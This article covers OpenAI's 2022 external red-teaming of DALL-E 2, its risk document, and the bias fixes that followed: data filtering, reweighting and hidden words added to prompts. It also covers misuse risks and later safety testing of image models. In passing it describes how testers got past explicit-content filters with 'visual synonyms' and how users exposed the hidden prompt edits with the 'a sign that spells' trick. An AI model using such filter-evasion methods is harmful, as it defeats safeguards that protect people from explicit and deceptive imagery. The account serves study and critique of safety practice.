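# The DALL-E 2 external red team and OpenAI's "Risks and Limitations" document (2022)

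## The outside testers, their advice and their later criticism

DALL-E 2 generates images from a user's text description. In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for ways the system could fail or do harm. In April, the company announced DALL-E 2 as the successor to the 2021 DALL-E, opened it to a few hundred people in a limited, non-commercial release called the Preview, and published its own account of the dangers and safeguards, "DALL·E 2 Preview: Risks and Limitations". Pamela Mishkin, Lama Ahmad, Miles Brundage and two colleagues wrote that document, which OpenAI now counts among its system cards. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces the company's use of outside testers at major launches back to DALL-E 2.

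In DALL-E 2, an earlier OpenAI model called CLIP turns a caption into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A second model, the prior, turns that list into another, which represents the main features of a picture that would fit the caption, such as its objects, colours and style. A third, the decoder, draws a picture with those features. Alberto Romero, who explained the design in an article for the website TOPBOTS, put the training set at about 650 million pairs of images and captions.

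Because the numbers fix only the main features, the decoder can draw many different pictures from the same list. OpenAI offered this as a function called variations. In one of its examples, based on a Dalí painting, the system kept the clocks, trees, colours and style but changed the number and position of the clocks and trees. Another function, inpainting, replaces part of an existing image with new content. The New York Times' *Meet DALL-E, the A.I. That Draws Anything at Your Command* (2022) describes a demonstration in which the OpenAI researcher Alex Nichol erased the trumpet from a picture of a teddy bear, asked for a guitar, and got one between the bear's arms. The same tool could add a person to a real photograph or remove one. Ahmad and colleagues give inpainting as an example of a novelty that calls for outside testers, because nobody yet has a reliable benchmark for it or enough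 experience to design one.

### Who tested the system

A red team looks for flaws in a system by thinking like someone who would attack or misuse it. An external red team is made up of people the developer does not employ. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives OpenAI's definition of red teaming: "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, an organisation or a piece of technology, usually by dedicated teams who adopt an attacker's outlook and methods. The phrases Romero quotes from the Risks and Limitations document match this definition word for word. The work in 2022 was mostly manual, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). People wrote the prompts and judged the pictures themselves.

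Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), the fullest press account of the launch, is the source for the number of testers and the month they were invited. OpenAI chose the testers itself. Ahmad, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told KQED in an interview for *The Cat Is Out of the Bag* that before launch the company had worked with people at universities and civil society organisations who had already thought hard about disinformation, bias, violent content and harmful imagery of children. She said they helped to develop the safeguards and make sure the safeguards worked.

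OpenAI acknowledged in the document that choosing people in this way had a drawback. According to Romero, the testers were mostly highly educated and came from English-speaking, Western countries, which limited what they were likely to find. OpenAI made much the same admission a year later about the testers of GPT-4, explaining that it had picked people for their research or experience in the risk areas, which favours those with higher degrees or industry jobs. The same explanation probably holds for DALL-E 2. The gap seems serious for an image system, since a picture can be insulting or serve as propaganda in one country and mean nothing to a viewer in another.

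Vox gives no details of the testers' pay, confidentiality terms or length of access. Romero writes that OpenAI decided to "hire" the team, but he quotes no terms. OpenAI's later *Red Teaming Network* pays its members, but this does not establish what the first 23 testers received. The testers had at most about two months between the invitation and the opening of the Preview.

It is also unclear how independent such a team can be. Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment as one purpose of external red teaming because it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. Yet in 2022 OpenAI chose the testers, and its employees wrote up the results. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which looks for safer ways to get the benefits of open release, recommends a community of independently selected professional red-teamers. The testers may have interests of their own,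 too. Many do research or run businesses in the same field, and Ahmad and colleagues concede that early access can give them an unfair head start.

At least one of the testers' discoveries led to a change before launch. They found that visual synonyms, harmless descriptions whose pictures look like something the rules forbid, could get past the defences against sexually explicit images. OpenAI then strengthened those defences. This is the company's own account from two years later, and it gives no figures, so it is unclear how much harder they became to get past.

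### Trusted users first

The testers also advised OpenAI on the launch. Vox reports that one of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI followed it. About 400 people got access at first. They were OpenAI employees and board members, along with academics and creative professionals whom the company had hand-picked, and none of them could use the system commercially. "This is not a product," Mira Murati, OpenAI's head of research, told The New York Times. She said the aim was to understand what the system could and could not do, and to build in safeguards.

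It is hard to say how much credit the advice deserves, because OpenAI was already in the habit of restricting access. It had first released GPT-3 to a limited group of vetted developers and companies. But those customers could use GPT-3 commercially while scholars were still probing it for bias, and OpenAI knew the model was biased when it gave them access. For instance, the model disproportionately associated Muslims with violence and terrorism. OpenAI had made a preliminary risk assessment of GPT-3, which Ahmad and colleagues describe as groundwork for the later external red teaming. Romero writes that most safety experts thought it unreasonable to sell access to the model while keeping researchers from analysing it.

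In 2021 Vox's reporter asked Sandhini Agarwal, of OpenAI's policy team, whether this order of events made sense. She answered that the strategy so far had been to let the two things happen in parallel, and that "maybe that should change for future models". The strategy changed with DALL-E 2, when outside researchers examined the system first and the people who got it next could not build a business on it. Vox called this a positive step.

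At launch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI planned eventually to offer DALL-E 2 as a tool for graphic artists and others. Access widened quickly. On 18 May, Jang (2022) announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI would begin to admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist, so the phase of hand-picked users lasted roughly six weeks. A beta version followed in July, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*. In September the company dropped the waitlist, and OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* reported more than 1.5 million active users.

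### What testers told the press

Pradeep (2022), in *AI art generator DALL·E mini is spewing awfully racist images*, relays *Wired* magazine's interviews with roughly half of the team. Some testers had recommended releasing the system without the ability to generate faces, a stricter limit than OpenAI adopted. One tester described eight attempts with phrases such as an angry man or a man in a prison cell, all of which returned men of colour.

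OpenAI did not remove faces. It asked early users not to share photorealistic pictures that included them and to flag any problem images, a practice that Jang believed had been effective. Ahmad told KQED that the company also barred users from uploading pictures of people. These measures address some of the same harms but are weaker than what the testers had asked for. A request not to share depends on users' goodwill, while a system that cannot draw a face protects people whatever its users intend. OpenAI could reasonably expect goodwill from 400 people it had chosen, but it kept the same request in place when it began admitting a thousand strangers a week.

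OpenAI had no obligation to take the testers' advice or to explain why it took only part of it. By 2024, OpenAI's own staff saw this gap. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming needs thresholds set from outside and some accountability for the risks testers discover.

### Whether to launch at all

Other critics thought that OpenAI should not yet have shown the system to the public at all. According to Vox, they argued that developers know these models have problems they don't know how to solve, and should let ethics research catch up before building and releasing more. Arthur Holland Michel, whom Romero quotes, asked why OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2 "knowing full well that it is still dangerous" and with no clear idea of how to prevent the harm. Romero thought that acknowledging a model's faults and deploying it anyway was almost as bad as never having looked for them. He also cited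 Mike Cook, who found the wording of one passage in the document "bizarrely detached", as if OpenAI had not created the system.

Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, responded for the company in Vox. He did not dispute the bias, which he called an industry-wide problem without a foolproof solution. He defended a limited release on the grounds that it shows researchers what goes wrong in actual use. Developers cannot foresee much of this, he said, so "it's valuable to get in contact with reality". Joanne Jang, also of OpenAI, made a similar point that July in a radio story carried by Michigan Public (2022). She spoke of "a lot of unknown unknowns" and of inviting more people as the company's confidence grew. Vox's reporter accepted that users would find unexpected problems, but doubted that this could justify even a small launch when so many problems were already known.

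That doubt seems fair for known faults. OpenAI didn't need 400 users to learn that a request for a flight attendant produces images of women, because its own document gave that example. Brundage's argument covers misuses that nobody has thought of. It justifies a release with known faults only if a small release does little harm while OpenAI learns from it.

Jang offers some evidence for that premise. Users made over 3 million images in the first weeks. Of the images they downloaded or shared publicly, less than 0.05% were flagged as possible breaches of the content policy, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, that would mean fewer than 1,500 flags and at most about 450 confirmed breaches. But the count includes only breaches that a person or filter noticed. It also leaves out most of what concerned the critics, since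 a stereotyped picture of a flight attendant doesn't necessarily break any rule.

Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, told Vox that the field had no standard metrics for bias and had barely studied how to measure it. The case for waiting therefore also has a gap, because without a metric a developer who agreed to wait would not know when its model was good enough to release. OpenAI had the same problem. Jang wrote that the company would admit people faster as it gained confidence in its safety system, but named no measure of that confidence.

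Rival developers were a separate concern. OpenAI conceded in the document that even a harmless Preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics". Brundage then told Vox that some of the company's researchers were themselves motivated by competition and were excited to get the system out "because they were seeing that others were catching up". His remark about some colleagues' mood does not prove that competition determined the release date, but it makes it less likely that the contact-with-reality argument was the whole explanation.

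Other developers were catching up. The New York Times reported that Boris Dayma, an independent researcher in Houston, had already used a research paper on an early DALL-E to build and release a simpler version. Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, was released later in 2022. Hany Farid, a deepfake expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that it had "zero guardrails". His group had a copy running within an hour. He said Google had a comparable system but refused to release it for fear of misuse. Farid praised OpenAI's safeguards as thoughtful, but thought that in some ways they no longer mattered, because the least careful developer sets the level of protection for everyone.

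Farid's point can support either side. OpenAI's launch added little harm if the technology was coming anyway, but the April announcement was probably one cause of what followed if launches spur one another on, as OpenAI had warned. Dayma's account suggests that who was invited to use DALL-E 2 mattered less than either side assumed, at least for the spread of the method, because he needed only a publication and OpenAI had released a new research paper along with it. Vox looked for ways to change the incentives and took several from a paper by the AI company Anthropic. Governments could give academics cheap computing power, so that people with no product to sell could study large models, and could turn voluntary good practice into standards and law.

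Later writers disagree about the restricted release. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) lists the restricted access, outside testing, filters and suspension of suspicious accounts, and reports no evidence that anyone successfully used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people without their consent. Researchers did get some explicit images past the filters. The lack of reported large-scale abuse is the best evidence that the cautious launch prevented harm, but it cannot separate the effect of restricting access from that of the other safeguards.

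*Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) calls the system "unsafe by design". It bases this criticism on the training data, which very probably included material similar to LAION-400M, a large collection of images and captions from the internet. OpenAI has declined to name its exact sources, so this is an inference, though a plausible one. If it is correct, neither the testers nor restricting access to a small number of users could have fixed the problem, because both came after training. OpenAI had earlier tried to fix part of the problem by filtering sexual content out of the training data, and found that DALL-E 2 then produced fewer images of women.

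## What the document said about bias, and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI's Risks and Limitations document described several biases in DALL-E 2's output, including the loss of women. The broadest was that the model tended to generate white people and Western settings when a prompt left the details open, as Romero reported for TOPBOTS. It also reproduced gender stereotypes about occupations, showing flight attendants as women and builders as men. Vox reprinted the document's pictures of lawyers to illustrate bias.

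A user who types "lawyer" hasn't asked for any particular race or gender. More detail can help, and Romero pointed out that "a person who is female and is a CEO leading a meeting" would produce very different pictures from "a CEO". He also thought that users shouldn't have to add such detail. That seems right, since the people most likely to add it already know about the problem.

The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) quotes OpenAI as saying that the system could reinforce stereotypes, erase or denigrate groups of people, work less well for them, or subject them to indignity. Both the model and its safeguards can cause erasure and indignity.

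### Filters that erase people

OpenAI made this point in the passage that Cook found detached. It warned that filters on training data or users' requests could block some people, such as those with disabilities or mental health conditions, more often than others. This filtering could then affect "what is seen as available and appropriate in public discourse". It was useful for OpenAI to treat a safeguard as a possible source of harm.

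A year later, a reporter for The Intercept ran into the problem when she asked DALL-E 2 for pills used in medication abortion, in the style of Matisse, and was told that the request might break the content policy. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told her that blocking prompts stops many harmless requests, lets many harmful ones through, and leaves almost no room for scientific discussion of reproduction. Because these were one reporter's trials, they show that blocking happened but not how often.

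Howe would rather have developers work on the training data. They could find all the sexualised images in it and either balance the numbers of men and women shown or remove the images. But he warned that filtering the data can make bias worse, and OpenAI's own experiment is the best evidence of this.

### What the data filter did

OpenAI removed sexual images and images of graphic violence from DALL-E 2's training data so that the model would not learn to make them. In June 2022 it explained how. For each category, staff wrote a specification, gathered a few hundred images that did or did not fit it, and trained a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. People then labelled more images to correct the classifier's mistakes. Some were images it had flagged, most of them harmless, and labelling these reduced its false alarms. Others resembled violent or sexual images it had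 missed.

OpenAI set the finished classifiers to remove any doubtful images. It reasoned that it could train the model on more data later, but that removing something the model had already learned would be much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the discarded images did not break the content policy.

To see what difference the filtering made, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an image generator that The Decoder describes as a direct predecessor of DALL-E 2. One version was trained on the full dataset and the other on the filtered one, with otherwise identical settings. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and graphic content, as OpenAI had hoped, but it was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men. Vox had attributed the drop in images of women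 to DALL-E 2 itself, but OpenAI's published comparison was between these two GLIDE models.

OpenAI suspected two causes. Even if the dataset contained as many women as men, it might show women in sexual contexts more often, so a filter for sexual images would remove more images of women. The classifiers used for filtering might also be biased, despite OpenAI's efforts to prevent it.

Every image came with a caption, so OpenAI could check hundreds of millions of images for a skew by counting words. The filters reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If each word had started out in 100 captions, 86 with "woman" and 94 with "man" would remain, and the share with "woman" would fall from 50% to about 47.8%.

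That shift is small compared with the change in the CEO pictures. Some kinds of image may have had much greater losses than the average, or the model may have exaggerated a majority that was already there. It is hard to tell because OpenAI gave no counts for the CEO pictures. Caption words are also a rough guide to what the images contain. A photograph of a woman captioned "our new CEO" would not count towards either word.

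### How reweighting works

OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the images left after filtering more weight in training. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 75% of the dogs but only 50% of the cats. If there were 100 pictures of each, 25 dogs and 50 cats would remain, so dogs would make up a third of the data. A model trained on it would probably generate too many cats.

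Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures its error on each image. Doubling the loss for each dog image has the same effect as showing the model that image twice, so the 25 dogs count as much as the 50 cats.

With real data, nobody knows in advance every kind of image that the filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to find them. It drew images evenly from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and had the classifier estimate which dataset each image came from. It then gave each image in the filtered dataset this weight:

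weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

The top line is the probability that an image like this one came from the unfiltered dataset, and the bottom line is the probability that it came from the filtered one. The two add up to 1, so if the first is 0.8, the second is 0.2 and the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images of this kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so counting each remaining image four times restores their original share.

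The formula gives the same result for the cats and dogs. Dogs are 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so each dog gets a weight of 1.5. Cats are 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 2/3 of the filtered data, so each cat gets a weight of 0.75. A dog therefore counts twice as much as a cat.

This second classifier had to be fairly crude. OpenAI worried that a powerful one might learn the filter's exact rule. It would then classify every surviving image as one the filter lets through and give them all the same weight, which would correct nothing. OpenAI therefore put a very simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model. This could pick up broad categories without predicting with certainty whether the filter would remove a particular picture.

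OpenAI then trained the filtered GLIDE model further with the new weights. The model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had found bias. In the weighted caption counts, filtering now reduced the frequency of one of the two words by 1% and increased the other's by 1%. The post swaps "man" and "woman" when it repeats the earlier figures, so it is unclear which new figure belongs to which word. Either way, women's share in the earlier example with equal starting numbers would now be within about half a percentage point of 50%.

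This is a good result for the problem OpenAI set itself, though the caption counts describe the training data, not the pictures a model makes from it. Reweighting also cannot restore a kind of image that the filter has removed completely, because no examples remain to be given more weight. OpenAI aimed only to stop the filtered model from being more biased than the unfiltered one, which already favoured male CEOs. It called bias in the original data a difficult problem that it was still studying, and did not address it in the post.

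### Words added to the prompt

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique that addressed some of the remaining bias. It applied to prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter", and was meant to make images of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. After the change, users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

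The "12x" figure measures how often users reported diversity, so it doesn't show that bias fell twelvefold. OpenAI published neither the starting rate nor the number of users and prompts. If the figure is a ratio of two percentages, at most about 8% of users can have reported diversity before the change, because twelve times any higher percentage would exceed 100%.

OpenAI did not explain the technique in its announcement, but users soon worked out that it was adding words to some prompts. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes an experiment that Andy Baio posted on Twitter the same day. He gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reports similar results from Richard Zhang of Adobe Research.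 He asked for a person holding a sign, ended the prompt at "says", and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK".

The trick works because the prompt stops where the text of the sign should begin. If the system adds a word to the end of the prompt, the model draws that word on the sign. Jamie Simon, of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless it is in the prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the company modified "underspecified" prompts, adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI declined to give the magazine access to run its own tests.

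Critics disliked both the method and the secrecy. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change a sticking plaster that made the system seem less biased. Offert and Phan wrote that OpenAI had fixed the user rather than the model. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected that while OpenAI kept the details to itself, outsiders could not judge how much bias the model had inherited or suggest better methods.

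Casey Fiesler, of the University of Colorado Boulder, was more favourable. She told The Daily Beast that the change was "better than nothing" and that one could argue "the output is what matters". This is a strong argument for someone who wants a picture of a firefighter. The method was also practical because OpenAI could apply it without retraining the model. But OpenAI could have used the same method openly. The world's population is also only one possible target, and it may suit a scene set in a particular country much less well than a picture of a firefighter who could be anywhere.

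### Stereotypes that remained

Adding words to a prompt can change the race and gender of the person in a picture. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) looked at a wider range of stereotypes in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. They worked mainly with Stable Diffusion, because its components can be inspected, and then tried some of the same ideas on DALL-E.

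They first asked Stable Diffusion for 100 photos of faces for each of ten descriptions, such as "an attractive person" or "a poor person". None of the prompts mentioned race, but the faces generated for "an attractive person" had features such as pale skin and blue eyes, and those for "a poor person" had dark skin.

They did the same for ten occupations and compared the results with US labour statistics. To classify the faces, they used photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender, averaged CLIP's numerical representations of the photographs for each group, and matched each generated face to the nearest average. This method classified 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% in the US workforce, and all of the housekeepers, nurses and flight attendants as female. CLIP is part of Stable Diffusion, so these percentages describe how the model represents the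 faces, and human viewers might have classified some of them differently.

In the United States, a larger share of cooks than of chefs identify as white. Stable Diffusion reversed this, showing most cooks as non-white and most chefs, who earn nearly twice as much, as white. So the model was not simply copying the workforce, though it may have been copying the pictures people publish of it. That would fit Offert and Phan's view that these systems portray the whiteness of Western visual culture all too accurately.

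In Stable Diffusion, more specific prompts often failed to prevent stereotypes. Most of the images for "a white poor person" still showed people with darker skin, sometimes with blue eyes.

Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E's pictures for occupations now showed a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features, and they credited OpenAI's safeguards for this. Other stereotypes remained. The house next to an African man was simpler and more worn-down than the one next to an American man. A "happy couple" was a man and a woman. For "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the visibly disabled person appeared to be listening to someone else, and the problem disappeared when they replaced "disabled" with "blonde".

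The July technique could hardly have prevented these results. The prompt about the African man already states his race and gender, and adding words about race or gender would not improve the condition of his house or show the disabled woman in charge. However, the evidence from DALL-E is thinner than that from Stable Diffusion. It consists of striking examples from the first page of results, without rates, so it cannot show how common these pictures were.

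Even the improvement for occupations is uncertain. Offert and Phan (2024) cite a test by researchers at Hugging Face and Leipzig University in which DALL-E 2 produced people who looked white and male 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "Director". The test also covered Stable Diffusion 2, a later model, so it probably took place after the July change. Its result is hard to reconcile with the varied images of people in occupations in the other study. The technique may have worked only for some prompts or some ways of reaching the system.

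### Later image models

Image generators have not become steadily fairer. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. Compared with US workforce data, the models underrepresented women by 20 to 46 percentage points on average. Women are 48% of American scientists, but 82% to 99% of the generated scientists were men. The bias grew from version 1.5 to SDXL, then fell partway back in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. OpenAI's GPT-image-1 did slightly better in a small comparison on five occupations.

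Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested what kinds of people two commercial systems depict by default. The systems were OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, in the versions available that January. He asked for "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", which should mean the same thing, and added the word "photorealistic" to each prompt. He ran each prompt 400 times on each system, producing 3,200 images, and used software to estimate gender, race and skin tone, with corrections for lighting. More than 96% of the people were white. Google's system produced more women, and OpenAI's produced more men.

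OpenAI introduced its technique in 2022 for this kind of prompt. Balestrio used GPT Image 1.5 through a developer interface, and OpenAI may treat prompts differently in its consumer products. But for people who build on that interface, the default OpenAI described in the Risks and Limitations document seems to have persisted through nearly four years of new models.

Naming a race in the prompt does not remove every bias either. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Their prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic and national labels with gender and occupation, and never mentioned looks. They scored the faces with software trained to predict how people would rate their attractiveness. On both main measures, every generator's faces for "White" scored higher on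 average than its faces for "Black" or "Nigerian".

Scoring software can be racially biased, so Alvero and colleagues also ran it on photographs of real people. The gap between white and Black faces in those photographs was 0.23 on one measure and 0.38 on the other, in standardised units, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 among the generated faces. The software's bias cannot account for the whole gap in the generated faces. A system that adds "Black" to a prompt can therefore make its pictures more diverse while still drawing Black people less flatteringly than white people.

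## What the document said about explicit images, harassment and disinformation

OpenAI's document covered deliberate misuse as well as the biased pictures that DALL-E 2 could produce for people who meant no harm. Its main concerns included explicit images, harassment and disinformation. In a summary sentence that the AI Incident Database quotes, OpenAI warned that without sufficient guardrails people could use models like DALL-E 2 to make "a wide range of deceptive and otherwise harmful content".

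### Explicit images

OpenAI used "explicit" as shorthand for nudity or sexual content, hate, and violence or harm. An early user quotes this definition in *or, of assumptions, biases and filters*, along with OpenAI's caveat that whether something is explicit depends on context. For example, people disagree about what counts as hate speech, and a swastika can appear in a history lesson or in a threat.

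OpenAI relied on filtered training data and on a prompt filter, which refuses a request before the system makes an image, but neither was enough. Even after the data filtering, the company wrote, DALL-E 2 "maintains the ability to generate" explicit content of every kind on its list. This is unsurprising because, as Romero pointed out for TOPBOTS, DALL-E 2 seems to have learned the elements of a scene separately, so it could combine them in ways that its training images never did. His examples include an astronaut lounging in a tropical resort in space. The system could probably assemble a violent scene in the same way, from elements that were harmless on their own.

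DALL-E 2 sometimes produced explicit images that the user had not asked for, which OpenAI called "spurious content". A prompt filter cannot prevent this, because the prompt contains nothing objectionable.

Visual synonyms were another gap, because a filter that checks only the words of a prompt can't detect what the picture will show. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI had strengthened its defences before launch, but in April the company wrote that an effective defence would still need prompt classifiers trained on the pictures that prompts lead to, as well as on explicit language.

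The filter also refused harmless requests. The early user could not get a picture of Moby Dick or one in the style of the painter Camille Pissarro, and suspected that a few letters in each name were to blame. *This Prompt Contains Prohibited Words* (2025) describes a medievalist's similar trouble with prompts taken from Prudentius, a poet who wrote 48 short descriptions of paintings of biblical scenes around the year 400. Many of the descriptions, which included the Nativity and the Crucifixion, contained words that DALL-E 2 prohibited. A longer list of banned words would have blocked more harmless requests without stopping visual synonyms.

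### Altered pictures of real people

The danger of harassment came mainly from inpainting. Romero's summary of the document gives the example of someone who edits a picture this way and uses it to threaten or harass a person. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) also singles out inpainting in its discussion of the document, because inpainting lets people change real scenes.

Editing an image with DALL-E 2 took little skill. Fortune (2022) explained at launch that a user put a box around part of the image and described the change. DALL-E 2 then tried to match the surrounding textures, shadows and reflections, which could make the result hard to tell from an untouched photograph.

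A prompt filter is poorly suited to catching this kind of harm. Someone could upload a photograph of a colleague who is recovering from alcoholism and ask for a glass of wine in her hand. The words "a glass of wine" are harmless, and the picture would seem harmless to anyone who doesn't know her. The harm depends on who she is and who receives the picture, and the filter has no information about either.

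*Imagen Editor and EditBench* (2022), a paper about a rival image-editing model, gives a similar example of someone editing a picture of a politician to include an illegal drug. The paper treats this as a risk that inpainting adds to those of ordinary text-to-image generation. That seems right, because a real photograph already contains the person's face and a believable setting, so the forger has to add only one detail.

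OpenAI's content policy prohibited such edits, but the company can enforce a prohibition only if it learns of violations. The person most likely to recognise a malicious edit is its victim, who may not know which program made it.

### Pictures of events that never happened

For disinformation, Romero gave the example of a fake picture of a burning building. Someone could also generate people talking or walking peacefully in front of a famous landmark to mislead the public about what was happening there. He thought deepfakes, which then usually relied on a different technique, might still work better for faces. But a fake picture of a fire doesn't need a recognisable face, so rules about faces wouldn't prevent it.

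A filter on political prompts would probably also miss a request for a picture of a burning building. An illustrator might want one for a book cover, and the deception begins only when someone posts the picture with a false caption.

OpenAI also warned that models like DALL-E 2 could affect "how people perceive the authenticity of content more generally". Wael Abd-Almageed, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, described the same danger in a press report excerpted by beSpacific: "Once the line between truth and fake is eroded, everything will become fake." A government could then dismiss a real photograph of a massacre as AI-generated. Better filters on DALL-E 2 would do little to prevent this, because the excuse is plausible once people know that convincing fakes are possible.

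### Older tools and the need for limited access

In its summary of the risks described in the document, the newsletter Year 2049 acknowledges that people could already fake photographs with editing software, but argues that DALL-E 2 made this much easier and faster than Photoshop, which takes time and effort to learn. Fortune similarly wrote that making realistic computer-generated pictures had previously required serious artistic skill.

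DALL-E 2's easy editing probably made a larger difference to harassment than to disinformation. A person who wants to spread a false story can often take a genuine photograph of an old fire and give it a new caption for free, so DALL-E 2 adds most when no suitable photograph exists. Harassment usually requires a picture of one particular person, and easy editing let people who would never have learned Photoshop make convincing forgeries.

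Because its filters were still flawed, OpenAI relied mainly on limiting access to prevent misuse. According to the early user, the company directly reminded the people it admitted that following its guidelines was important. Limiting access was a sensible answer to harms that depend on context, because a filter cannot detect why someone wants a glass of wine in a photograph. A company that controls access can at least select people who are unlikely to abuse the tool and remove anyone who does.

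Romero thought the document implied that OpenAI did not know how to handle these problems without controlling access, and that it would be unable to monitor every use once anyone could join. OpenAI dropped its waitlist within six months of the launch, giving up the safeguard it had relied on most.

### The violation figures from May 2022

Jang's May update gives some idea of how common misuse was while access was still limited. Under 0.05% of downloaded or shared images were flagged, and reviewers confirmed roughly 30% of those flags as violations. This implies a violation rate below 0.015%, or fewer than 1 in 6,600 downloaded or shared images. OpenAI closed the accounts responsible.

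These percentages cover only the images that users downloaded or shared, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant but who is responsible anyway* applied them to all 3 million images that users had made by then. OpenAI did not publish how many images users downloaded or shared.

Concentrating on downloaded and shared images makes sense, because a picture usually has to leave the system before anyone can use it to harass or deceive others. But this focus probably misses much of the spurious content, because a user who gets an unwanted explicit picture sees it on the screen and has little reason to download it.

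Reviewers rejected 70% of flags, which suggests that OpenAI's detection system flagged images readily, even at the risk of false alarms. That is somewhat reassuring, but the figure doesn't show how many violations the system missed. OpenAI could have estimated that number by having people review a random sample of unflagged images. The estimate would still leave out some violations, because reviewers would probably approve images like the one of the colleague with the wine.

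The figures come from users whom OpenAI had mostly chosen for their trustworthiness. They are good evidence that this group rarely made images that obviously broke the rules, but a poor guide to what the public would do.

### Changing rules about faces

When DALL-E 2 launched, OpenAI said it had used "advanced techniques" to prevent photorealistic images of real people's faces, including those of public figures. It also asked early users not to share photorealistic faces, even of invented people, so users did not have to work out whether a face belonged to someone real.

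In June 2022, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI relaxed this restriction and began to allow realistic faces of people who do not exist. Such images raise fewer consent problems, but they can still help someone build a false identity.

OpenAI tightened the rules for real people in July. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, which also introduced the diversity technique, says the system now rejected both uploads containing realistic faces and attempts to create the likeness of celebrities and prominent politicians.

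The two restrictions protected different people. A user can ask for a famous politician by name, because the model was probably trained on many captioned photographs of that politician. It is unlikely to be able to depict a user's neighbour from her name, so a forger would have to upload a photograph of her. The ban on uploads was therefore the main protection for private individuals, who are the people an ex-partner or classmate is most likely to harass.

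Later in 2022, OpenAI lifted its ban on uploading and editing faces. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* quotes the company's email to users, which cited a reconstructive surgeon who used DALL-E to help patients visualise results and filmmakers who wanted to edit scenes with people in them. The complete ban had prevented these real benefits. OpenAI said it had built "new detection and response techniques to stop misuse", but it now had to judge whether a particular edit was malicious, which is much harder than enforcing a ban with software that detects faces.

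OpenAI returned to the stricter approach when it released Sora 2, a new video generator, in 2025. The *Sora 2 System Card* describes an initial release by limited invitation, with restrictions on uploading images of photorealistic people and on all video uploads.

### How OpenAI tests image models in 2026

All three of the document's concerns remain. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published on 8 September 2026, warns that the model's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes. It mentions political and sexual imagery, and pictures of real people, places or events.

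The safeguards now examine more than the words of a prompt. With DALL-E 3, OpenAI put ChatGPT in front of the image model so that the chatbot could refuse some requests, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies. A second model, trained to reason about a user's intent, then examines the text together with any uploaded images for malicious edits. It also checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

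These additions address weaknesses that OpenAI had described in 2022. Checking the finished picture can catch visual synonyms and spurious content because the check depends more on the image than on the prompt's wording. Examining the upload and the request together may help the system detect when an otherwise harmless phrase would be damaging in a particular photograph. It still cannot account for facts that appear in neither, such as the colleague's history with alcohol.

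OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. The table compares some of the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in the release, with those for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0.

| Type of prompt | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Unsafe image shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
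| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Violent and non-violent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| All prompts, including other types | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |

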